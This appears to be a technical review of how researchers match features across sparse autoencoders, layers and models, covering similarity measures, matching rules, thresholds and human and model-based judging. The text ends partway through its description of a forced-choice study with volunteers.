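# How people and language models judge whether two neural-network features share a meaning

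## What a feature is and what it means for two to be the same

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a neural network produces its outputs. Much of this work breaks the network's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as legal citations or forms of the word "grow". Researchers can extract thousands or millions of features from one model, and they often need to know whether two of them mean the same thing. Numerical comparison can only partly answer this, so a person or a language model also reads about the two features and judges whether their meanings match.

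*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) used a numerical method to pair features from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google with 26 layers. One pair joins a feature in layer 19, "references to sports players, particularly their stats and achievements", to one in layer 20, "references to players and their performance statistics in sports contexts". Most readers would call these the same feature, even though they are in different layers, their descriptions are worded differently, and neither description guarantees that the model uses them alike. A clear standard for sameness matters more for pairs that intuition can't settle, such as "terms related to health and safety issues" and "keywords related to cancer, fraud, and medical conditions", which the same method also matched.

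### Features, dictionaries and explanations

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The philosopher Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron (one number in the list) usually responds to several unrelated things. A feature is therefore more plausibly a direction in the space of hidden states, spread over many neurons.

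A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find those directions. Its encoder turns the hidden state *h* into a list *z* of feature activities, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of *h* from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The *W* terms are matrices of learned weights, the *b* terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of *z* to zero and keeps the rest positive. Training pushes the rebuilt state close to the original while keeping the number of active entries small. Some SAEs limit that number with a penalty on activity, while TopK SAEs keep only the *k* largest entries. Each entry of *z* is the activity of one feature. The corresponding column of the decoder matrix is that feature's direction, which the decoder adds to the rebuilt state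 in proportion to the activity. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

The dictionary that contains the layer-19 sports feature has 16,384 entries, about 73 of which are active on an average token. According to Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features, the sports feature is active on 0.135% of tokens, or roughly one in 740.

None of this shows what the feature is about. To find out, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and collects passages on which the feature is active, called its activating examples. A person or, more often now, a language model then writes an explanation, a short description of what the passages have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 examples drawn from the whole range of a feature's activity and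 told it to summarise them succinctly. Some pipelines also supply the output words that the feature makes more or less likely. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the explanation of the layer-19 feature.

Features need not come from SAEs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) argue that a model's ordinary neurons can serve as features. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen language model on each pass, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could also tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron, and they concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. If they are right, we can also ask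 whether two neurons share a meaning, though the comparison is more complicated when a neuron has more than one.

### Four senses of "same"

The strictest sense of "same" compares the learned weights, though in practice it requires them to be similar rather than equal. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, since shuffling an SAE's features gives an SAE that computes the same function (Paulo and Belrose). Scale is arbitrary too, because doubling a direction and halving its activity leaves their product unchanged. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore treat two dictionaries as equivalent when each direction in one equals some direction in the other multiplied by a non-zero number. They measure how close two dictionaries are to this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and they ignore its sign. Ignoring the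 sign is generous, because activities in a typical SAE never go below zero, so a reversed direction pushes the hidden state the opposite way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign and counts a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, which allows two directions to differ by up to about 46 degrees.

Weights can also be compared only if the two dictionaries describe the same space. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder directions are a poor guide across many layers because SAEs at different layers learn to reconstruct different distributions of hidden states. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection containing the Gemma 2 pair started from the same random seed,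 and they think the good matches between layers likely depend on that.

Checking whether two features are active on the same inputs avoids the problem of incompatible spaces. *Towards Universality* (2024) applies this test to Pythia and Mamba, two language models with different architectures. It runs a million tokens through both and finds, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose activity correlates with it most strongly. The match can be one-sided, because the Mamba feature may correlate more strongly with a different Pythia feature.

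Two features can also share a meaning to a reader, if the reader would describe them in the same way after looking at their activating examples or at good explanations of them. This depends on how fine a distinction the reader needs. A reader interested in topics will merge "hockey statistics" with "football statistics", while one tracing how a model answers a hockey question will keep them apart.

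Two features have the same effect if they change the model's output in the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish input-oriented descriptions, which predict what will activate a feature, from output-oriented ones, which predict what the feature contributes to the generated text. In everyday use, people call both of these what a feature "means".

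Gemma 2's sports features show that a feature's meaning and its effect don't always match. Neuronpedia lists the words that each feature's direction promotes most. The table compares the layer-19 feature with one from layer 16 and one from layer 24. GPT-4o mini wrote all three explanations.

| Layer | Explanation | Some of the words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | "references to player statistics and performances in sports contexts" | midfielder, midfield |
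| 19 | "references to sports players, particularly their stats and achievements" | rookie, freshman, newcomer, winger |
| 24 | "details about player statistics and rankings in sports" | players, athletes, and "players" in French, Spanish and Dutch |

The words that the three features promote suggest that they do different jobs, although the explanations alone would give good reason to group them together. These words are rough evidence, because the lists also contain junk such as "WireFormatLite" and come from projecting a direction straight onto the vocabulary, which ignores the effect of the remaining layers. Interpreting the list is fairly safe for the layer 24 feature, which is close to the output. That feature looks like part of how the model comes to write the word "players".

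The choice of explainer model can also affect the verdict. In a second explanation on Neuronpedia, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describes the layer-24 feature as "sports players and athletes". The same model described the layer-16 feature as "sports statistics points and assists". Someone comparing those two descriptions might well judge the features to be different.

Conversely, one feature can have explanations that seem to describe different features. For a feature in layer 20, Neuronpedia shows explanations by three language models: "terms related to athletic performance metrics and physical attributes", "Player skill or talent evaluation" and "traits and abilities". The feature's weights, activity and effect are the same whichever explanation is used, but a judge who saw the first and last side by side could reasonably think they described two features.

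People and model judges assess whether two features have the same meaning. A person who reads activating examples also gets some evidence about shared activity, though only from the passages shown. A model judge that compares two explanations has less direct evidence, because it works from texts about the features and lacks whatever the explainer left out. Neither ordinarily has access to the weights, or to the features' effect on the output unless someone adds it to the material. Researchers do not always separate these senses of sameness. Cao and colleagues set out to approximate an ideal distance that is small when two features play similar "semantic or functional roles", which combines meaning and effect. Song and colleagues leave the definition of functional equivalence to future work.

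### Sharing a meaning is less than being the same feature

Much of the literature uses "feature" for the learned unit. Paulo and Belrose call the unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept it may represent, so two latents can share a feature while remaining separate units. This distinction matters for the two sports features. They belong to different dictionaries at different layers, so the most anyone can establish is that they are counterparts. A shared description is weak evidence even of that. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined a human-annotated collection in which the label "plural nouns" covers 101 distinct features across 18 layers and four model components.

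Identity is also transitive, so if A is the same feature as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Shared meaning, however, can weaken along such a chain until the first and last features have little in common. It can also be one-sided. For example, a large SAE may split a small SAE's broad feature into several narrow ones, each of which overlaps in meaning with the broad feature but is not its counterpart.

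Sometimes a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, even though the second SAE has missed nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, changing only the random seed. Some features almost never reappeared in another run. Together, however, these unstable features spanned a lower-dimensional region of the space that did reappear. The runs divided this same region into different features, so there may be no right answer when a judge is asked to find the counterpart of one of them.

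### Who needs the verdict, and what a mistake costs

Researchers most often ask whether two features are the same in order to check reproducibility. If a second training run yields different features, then any finding that rests on the first run's features may be an accident of its starting point. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared between two runs of a 131,000-feature SAE on Llama 3 8B. In the much smaller GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, a feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs on average. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Researchers who wrongly judge two features to be the same mistake an artefact for a stable fact about the model. If they miss a real match, they waste labour, because, as Song and colleagues stress, they can reuse an old interpretation only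 if they recognise the feature when it turns up again. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that even when a feature does recur, its recurrence does not validate the meaning someone has given it.

Researchers who track features across layers want to know whether the model keeps a concept or turns it into something else. If they wrongly accept a match, they miss the transformation, and if they wrongly reject one, they report that a concept has vanished and a new one has appeared. Matching errors also matter in circuits, which are graphs of how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. A circuit can contain hundreds of features, and researchers often group those with similar meanings by hand to make it readable. If they group two features with different roles, they hide a step of the computation. Researchers who compare models, such as Pythia and Mamba, make the broader claim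 that different architectures arrive at the same concepts, and they overstate it if they match features too leniently.

Missed matches and false matches differ most in the harm they do when the goal is to remove duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, discarded near-copies using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, and built new SAEs from what remained. A missed duplicate only takes up one slot in the pool, but a false match deletes a distinct feature, and there is no particular reason to expect later training to restore it.

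A judge can also score a new explanation of a single feature by whether it means the same as a reference explanation. Grindrod compared human and model-written labels for features that are active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. For one feature, the person wrote "Physical/human-body-related verbs" and the model wrote of physical actions and states "involving force or effort". Grindrod went back to the activating examples, found phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", and concluded that the model's label was somewhat inaccurate. For another, the person described the words the feature predicts (me, myself, I), while the model mostly listed the words on which it is active, so both labels could be right without matching. A judge that is too lenient rewards vague explanations, and one that is too strict penalizes fair paraphrases. Errors in the reference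 affect the score whichever judge is used.

These uses also require different kinds of verdict. Deleting a duplicate or counting reproduced features requires a yes or a no. Tracking a concept that changes gradually over several layers suits a graded answer, and Balagansky and colleagues had their model judge choose among "SAME", "MAYBE" and "DIFFERENT". Song and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10. Finer scales keep information that a yes or no loses, but averaging the scores can hide how they are distributed. When Song and colleagues had a model rate the explanations of matched pairs whose cosine similarity lay between about 0.34 and 0.58, the mean score was 4.12. The pairs could all be loosely related, or a few could be true counterparts and the rest unrelated, and someone deciding which pairs to merge would need to know which.

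## Finding pairs to judge and what numerical similarity leaves open

The Gemma 2 dictionary that holds the layer-19 sports feature has 16,384 features. Comparing each of them with every feature in another dictionary of the same size would mean judging about 268 million pairs, which would take eight and a half years at one second per pair. Even if every feature had exactly one counterpart, only one pair in 16,384 would be a true match, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs would have about a 6% chance of containing one. Researchers therefore pick candidates with a numerical method and ask a person or a model to read only those. Because the judge sees only these candidates, they can reject a bad pair but can't recover a good one that the method missed.

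### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

A matching method needs a measure of similarity and a rule for picking partners. The cheapest measure is the cosine similarity between the direction *d* of feature *i* in dictionary A and the direction *d′* of feature *j* in dictionary B:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

Researchers usually compare features by their decoder directions. One reason to prefer these to encoder weights, which Bussmann and Leask give in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, is that training shapes the encoder partly to keep other features from interfering, while the decoder direction determines what the feature contributes to the model.

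Activation correlation ignores the weights. The researcher runs the same *N* tokens through both models, records each feature's activity *z* on every token *t*, and computes

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\,(z_i(t)-\mu_i)\,(z'_j(t)-\mu'_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a feature's activity. For this to work across models, both must cut text into the same tokens. Cao and colleagues propose another measure for features at different layers. They describe a feature by the hidden states on which it is active, weighted by how active it is, and project these collections into a shared space. They then compute how far one collection would have to move to coincide with the other, which mathematicians call the Wasserstein distance.

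The simplest rule pairs each feature in A with its nearest neighbour in B, the *j* with the highest similarity. Several features in A can then end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching prevents this by choosing, out of all ways to pair the two dictionaries off, the pairing π with the highest total similarity:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i s_{i\,\pi(i)}$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing, so researchers usually call the procedure Hungarian matching. Balagansky and colleagues used it to pair the Gemma 2 features. The two rules can disagree with as few as three features on each side:

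| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, pairs A3 with B2, and leaves B3 unmatched. Hungarian matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 1.85. It leaves out the best pair in the table, A1 with B1, because A2 has no good alternative to B1, and the best total that includes that pair is 1.40. Both rules also pair A3 with a feature in B, although none resembles it, so researchers set a minimum similarity and treat any pair below it as unmatched.

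In real dictionaries, the choice of rule barely changes how many features match. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours because they take less computation, then repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm and got nearly the same set of matched features (an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would be identical). Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. Where a feature's nearest neighbour was closer than its Hungarian partner, that neighbour was already paired with another feature, as B1 is in the table. But EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported that Hungarian matching of 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

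A judge, however, cares which pairs are chosen as well as how many. Someone shown only A1 and B2 can't tell that B1 was closer. Such crowding can arise when a dictionary contains near-copies of its own features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counted an average of 161 duplicated features in one set of GPT-2 SAEs, 27 in a TopK set, and 517 in a third design. For judging, keeping each feature's two or three nearest neighbours is safer than relying on a single assigned partner.

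### Where the 0.7 threshold comes from

Most studies set the minimum similarity at 0.7. Bussmann and Leask, who used it to compare GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, say they chose it "somewhat arbitrarily", but they had some evidence for it. They added each feature of the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Of the 657 features with no neighbour above 0.7, 628 reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 879 features with a neighbour above 0.7, 598 increased the error because the smaller dictionary already covered what they represented. The other 281, about a third, still added information.

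Paulo and Belrose apply the threshold more strictly. They run Hungarian matching twice, once on encoder weights and once on decoder directions, and call a feature shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities reach 0.7. According to EleutherAI's post, the 0.7 threshold excludes more than 99% of the features for which the two matchings disagree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the two matchings will almost surely agree if two training runs converge on the same underlying features, which gives a theoretical reason to care when they disagree. These methods compare only weights, so they don't show how low the similarity can fall before a reader stops seeing the same meaning.

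The test case was a pair of SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, so only the random seed differed. EleutherAI's post reported that 53% of the features were shared. The later ICLR 2026 paper, using the same definition, reports 42%, which is the figure to use. For the 131,000-feature SAE on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction is 30%, as mentioned earlier. Training more SAEs reduces the fraction of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this fraction appeared to level off above zero.

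These percentages depend on the matching rule, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three numbers: the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour, the fraction of features for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that passes Paulo and Belrose's full test.

Paulo and Belrose's similarities fall into a high cluster and a low one, but their examples give less support than they seem to for a cut between the two. At 0.97, both explanations describe adverbs of frequency such as "often". At 0.44, one explanation describes abbreviated references in legal citations and the other says "Punctuation marks". For pairs below 0.7, however, they deliberately selected cases in which the explanation scored well in one run and badly in the other. This detection score measures how accurately a model that reads only the explanation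 can pick out the texts that activate the feature. "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49, no better than chance, so we can learn almost nothing from it about what its feature responds to. The two features may well differ, but we can't determine that from these explanations.

An overall percentage also doesn't show which features match. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models and found that 44% to 68% of a dictionary's features recurred across seeds. But in five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 features whose removal most damaged predictions recurred in another run.

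Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large values in the hidden states, which can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from one feature that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and cancel each other out in other directions. Each run learns a different set of these features. They make up about 1% of a dictionary but are concentrated at the top of the importance ranking. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. A researcher who selects features by importance and then looks for counterparts could therefore get a very misleading picture of the rest of the dictionary.

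### Why another group finds that most features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that a model's representations are built from a fixed stock of basic features, and that an SAE recovers the most common ones first. If so, a larger dictionary should keep the features a smaller one found and add rarer ones. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

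A feature is persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features for one model and 69.4% for the other were persistent when a match required a decoder cosine similarity of 0.7. When a match instead required an activation correlation of 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Between dictionaries trained on different data, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% of directions from principal component analysis, an older method.

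This conflicts with Paulo and Belrose less than it seems to, because the two studies asked different questions. Paulo and Belrose asked how much of one large dictionary reappears in another of the same size. Peng and colleagues asked what happens to the features of a small dictionary, which tend to be common, when there are up to 32 times as many candidates to match them with. All 4,096 features of the small dictionary could persist and still make up only 3% of the largest one. Peng and colleagues' main test also compares only the decoders, so the encoders don't have to match.

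Their matching procedure also differs from Hungarian matching. They link any two features whose similarity is at least 0.7, then find the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs among those links. A feature counts as matched whether its partner is its closest neighbour or barely above the threshold. They also report a stricter version, which keeps a link only if neither feature has another. In the three-by-three example, the usual version matches two of the three features, while the strict version matches none because A1 links to both B1 and B2, and B1 links to both A1 and A2. The gap is much smaller on real dictionaries, at least across training data, where the strict version still matched 25% to 57% of features.

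Peng and colleagues match the small dictionary to each larger one separately, so a feature can persist without one concept running through the whole series. Two directions that each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to a third can be at right angles to each other. In the worst case, a feature's partners in the 8,192-feature and 131,072-feature dictionaries could therefore have nothing in common. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that this is rare, and a judge could check by comparing the partners with each other.

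### Pairs above the threshold can still behave differently

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on the output of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one feature's contribution at a layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's Hungarian match from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed.

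No pair passed in these settings unless both its encoder and decoder similarities exceeded 0.7. Exceeding 0.7 was no guarantee, however. In the worst setting 208 of 512 such pairs failed, and in the best 226 of 2,016. Li gives a formula that helps to explain why. Measured at the layer itself, the squared error from substituting one feature for the other, as a fraction of the original feature's squared contribution, is

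$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activities over all tokens, and *r* is the strength of the second feature's activity relative to the first's. If the two features are equally strong and *c* and ρ are both 0.7, the error is 1.02, slightly worse than the error of 1 from a substitute that contributes nothing. The product of *c* and ρ would have to reach 0.875 to bring the error down to 0.25, the level Li allows.

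Two features that fail this test may still look the same to a reader, because having the same effect is different from having the same meaning. But the result rules out the common shortcut of treating every pair above 0.7 as interchangeable and sending only the doubtful pairs to a judge.

### Pythia, Mamba and the matches that a threshold misses

The opposite error, missing features that do share a meaning, is clearest in *Towards Universality* (ICLR 2025), which compares Pythia and Mamba. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature most correlated with each Pythia feature.

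The best match among almost 590,000 candidates will look fairly good by chance, so the researchers needed a baseline. They replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones that had the same number of features and the same sparsity, and repeated this 16 times. They estimated that the average best correlation with random SAEs would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, sets a similar baseline for cosine similarity by matching two dictionaries of random directions.

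The average similarity between Pythia features and their closest matches in Mamba was 0.681, and more than a quarter of Pythia features had a match above 0.95. The average was 0.725 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and 0.806 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia. The Pythia–Mamba average is therefore 0.319 below a perfect 1, but 0.194 of that shortfall appears when only the SAEs change, and another 0.081 when the language model is retrained. Changing the architecture adds only 0.044. The average is higher, at 0.74, when the search starts from Mamba features and looks for matches in Pythia, which the researchers attribute to Mamba having more layers of simple features.

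They then read a number of matched pairs and noticed that the correlation tracked something other than shared meaning. They illustrate this with four pairs, whose explanations GPT-4o wrote:

| Correlation | One feature | Its match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.830 | phrase "more or less" | phrase "more or less" |
| 0.682 | the token "in", indicating location or placement | the preposition "in", indicating time or location |
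| 0.355 | specific kinds of intellectual works or parts of them | multisyllabic words related to books, videos and events |
| 0.295 | concept of being, or a state of being | "was", with the pronoun or verb before it |

A threshold of 0.7 would keep only the first row, but most readers would also keep the second, and many would keep the third. The last row is harder to judge, and its correlation is little help because it is not far above the random average.

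Wang and colleagues concluded that highly correlated pairs are mostly simple features, while pairs with a broader theme tend to correlate between 0.3 and 0.8. To test this, they gave GPT-4o ten short passages for each feature, with the feature's activity on every token, and asked it to grade the feature's complexity. A 1 meant a single token, a 2 a single word with variations in spelling or language, a 3 a phrase or category, and a 4 a high-level structure such as "return statements in code". Features with higher grades had lower correlations, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythias. The pattern was weaker between SAEs trained on the same model.

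GPT-4o's instructions also included a grade of 5, for features that fire in diverse contexts with one unifying theme, such as "feelings of togetherness". The argument matters most for these features, but the 2024 preprint of *Towards Universality* notes that few features got this grade and that the figure omits them.

Human grading gives only weak support for GPT-4o's grades. In Appendix I, human experts graded 64 of the features for complexity, and GPT-4o's grades explained only 29% of the variation in theirs, a correlation of about 0.54. For a second grade, which measured how consistent a feature's passages were, GPT-4o's grades explained 17% of the variation on 32 features. Random grading errors would weaken a real trend rather than create one, so the link between complexity and correlation is probably real. A systematic error could have produced part of it, for example if GPT-4o gave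 a low grade to any feature whose top passages repeated a word. GPT-4o also graded each feature separately, so the claim that weakly correlated pairs share a theme rests on the researchers' own reading of pairs they picked.

There is also an arithmetical reason to expect the effect. Suppose two features are active on exactly the same ten tokens out of a million, all about books. On the five tokens that mention novels, one feature has an activity of 3 and the other of 1. On the five that mention textbooks, the values are swapped. The features' correlation is 0.6, so they fail a threshold of 0.7 even though they are always active on the same tokens. If the activities are 9 and 1, the correlation falls to 0.22. A feature that responds to a single token can vary much less in this way, because its inputs are all alike. A feature with a broad theme covers many kinds of passage, and the kind it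 responds to most strongly can differ between training runs. It may also miss some kinds altogether, which lowers the correlation too. Two equally rare on/off features that share half of their tokens correlate at only about 0.5.

A fixed threshold therefore removes abstract features more often than simple ones. A researcher who counts only the remaining features will overstate how much two models differ, especially on the abstract concepts that usually interest people most. Wang and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting, for each feature, the correlation found between the two Pythias. The difference was below 0.05 for more than 60% of features. But they couldn't identify any feature as unique to one architecture, because correlation doesn't distinguish a feature that is missing from Mamba from one that is present but activates most strongly on different inputs. They warn that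 other methods of comparing models can lead to the same mistake.

Filtering candidate pairs can remove features that share a meaning before anyone judges them. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features by their highest activation correlation. They dropped pairs whose strongest tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept a pair only if the two features shared at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens. That was reasonable for comparing the overall geometry of two dictionaries, which was their purpose. But a feature for literary works that peaks on "treatise" and one that peaks on "biography" would fail the keyword test, so no judge would compare them.

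### Drawing the sample

A sample for judging has to include pairs that fall below the threshold. The researcher can divide the nearest-neighbour pairs into bands of similarity, such as below 0.3, 0.3 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.9 and above 0.9, and draw equally from each. Because the bands contain very different numbers of pairs, the researcher has to weight each result by its band's share of the dictionary. If 42% of features pass the threshold, and the judge accepts 95% of those pairs and 20% of the rest, the estimated share of features with a counterpart is 0.42 × 0.95 + 0.58 × 0.20, or about 52%. More than a fifth of those counterparts come from pairs below the threshold.

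The sample should also balance the kinds of feature it contains. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that recur in almost every run are active more than twice as often as those that almost never recur. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations of features that almost never recur and in 11.3% of the others. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from a single explanation. A judge could therefore do well on an unbalanced sample without comparing features, just by noticing that those about word fragments seldom have counterparts. To prevent this, the sample should include word-fragment features that do match and broad, meaningful ones that don't.

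Random pairs measure how often a judge accepts unrelated features. Li makes them by keeping the features from the matched pairs and shuffling their partners, which is better than drawing new features because only the pairing changes. None of Li's 4,608 shuffled pairs passed the removal test.

Such pairs are easy to reject, so the sample also needs hard negatives, which are pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. The hierarchies that Peng and colleagues extracted are a good source. Their largest dictionary for one model contains 114,762 pairs of a broad feature and a narrower one beneath it, and one chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. A passage about Coltrane should activate all three features, and a lenient judge might call any two of them the same. A feature's second-nearest neighbour is another source, but someone should read those pairs before labelling them negative,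 because a dictionary can contain real duplicates.

Features with no match above the threshold should go to the judge with their closest neighbours. Bussmann and Leask describe one such feature, which responds to "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary respond to "suggest/note/report" (similarity 0.35), to "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and to words about protection and security (0.30). If a judge accepts one of these, the threshold may have missed a match or the judge may be too lenient. Reading the activating examples more closely can usually show which. The judge must also be able to answer "none of these", since unstable features may have no counterpart.

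Finally, the sample needs pairs that are certain to match. Li made some by copying an SAE, shuffling the order of its features and rescaling their weights so that every contribution stayed the same. All 640 of these pairs passed the removal test. But an exact copy is too easy for a reader to match, because its activating examples are identical to the original's. A harder control splits one feature's examples into two sets that share no passages and presents them as if they came from two features. If the judge works from explanations, the explainer writes a separate explanation from each set. Any verdict of "different" is then a mistake by the judge or the explainer.

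## Judgement by people

Researchers commonly judge a candidate pair by reading both features' activating examples themselves, which is the quickest method. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that hand-picked examples and indirect structural measures still dominate the evaluation of SAEs for image models. Controlled tests, in which people judge pairs without knowing what the researcher hopes to find, are much rarer.

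### What a researcher notices, and what can mislead them

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained two one-layer language models from different random seeds and an SAE on each. They took the first dictionary's features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). For each one they found the feature in the second dictionary with the highest activation correlation, which was between 0.85 and 0.92 in all four cases. They then looked at what activated both features and which next tokens each one promoted. They judged all four pairs to be alike and called the Arabic counterpart "strikingly similar".

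The researchers closely inspected four pairs, chosen because they had already studied the first feature in each. They call these features "cherry-picked". All four pairs were better matched than most, with correlations above 0.72, the median best correlation for features in the first dictionary.

Close reading did reveal similarities that did not show up in the correlations. A plot showed that the two Arabic features both strongly promoted Arabic tokens, even though their effects on the next token had a correlation of only 0.23. The plot also showed that the correlation was low because of many tiny effects on unrelated tokens, which the researchers attributed to interference from other features. In another pair, the activations had a correlation of 0.98, but the effects were negatively correlated. Both features were active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations,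 and the only token that both strongly promoted was the full stop that follows it.

A patient reader can also separate features that look like duplicates. The first dictionary had three features for base64. One responded more to letters and another to digits, but the third had no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces, and worked out that it was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A rater working quickly would probably have called it a duplicate.

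The freedom to interpret the evidence also lets a researcher's expectations influence the judgement. The explanation of the Arabic pair's low correlation is convincing, but a researcher who expected the two features to differ could have cited the same 0.23 as proof. When one person knows the hypothesis, picks the examples and makes the judgement, nobody else can tell how much of the judgement is based on the features.

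Researchers often leave the criterion vague as well. *ADAG* (2026), a study of circuits, describes the usual practice as grouping features when they "seem to play a similar role". Paulo and Belrose report a qualitative impression that shared features tend to occur in similar contexts and that unmatched ones are usually unrelated. The case study in *Towards Universality* describes its sample only as "a number of" pairs. In *Linguistic Universals*, a short proposal, Zhou and Salhan (2025) plan to match features across models of different languages. They specify three baselines and 95% confidence intervals for the numerical matching. They also promise example sentences for "qualitative validation" of the matched features, but do not state how many features they will examine or give a rule for rejecting one.

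Some safeguards take little effort. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) classified the first 100 of 32,768 features at each stage of a model's training. The order of features is arbitrary, so this rule prevents cherry-picking. The paper also defined separate categories for identical tokens, tokens with the same meaning ("cat" and its Japanese equivalent) and tokens with related meanings ("cat" and "dog"). It used these categories to sort the texts that activate a single feature, but they would also work for a pair of features.

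Even a small team can use blinding. To test whether features are easier to interpret than neurons, Bricken and colleagues had one team member, Adam Jermyn, blindly score 412 ranges of activity from 162 features and neurons against a written rubric. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. This is much stronger evidence than an unblinded reading, although it still depends on one person's standards.

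### A forced-choice test with eight volunteers

In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked people outside the study to judge whether features shared a meaning. They trained SAEs on different image models so that feature number *k* in one dictionary should correspond to feature number *k* in another. They measured how well this worked with an automatic score, and wanted to know whether people would see the same correspondence.

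In each trial, the participant saw a reference set of images, the ones that most strongly activate some feature *k* in one model. Two candidate sets from a second model appeared below it in random order, one for that model's feature *k* and the other for a feature chosen at random. The participant clicked on the set that looked more similar to the reference. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

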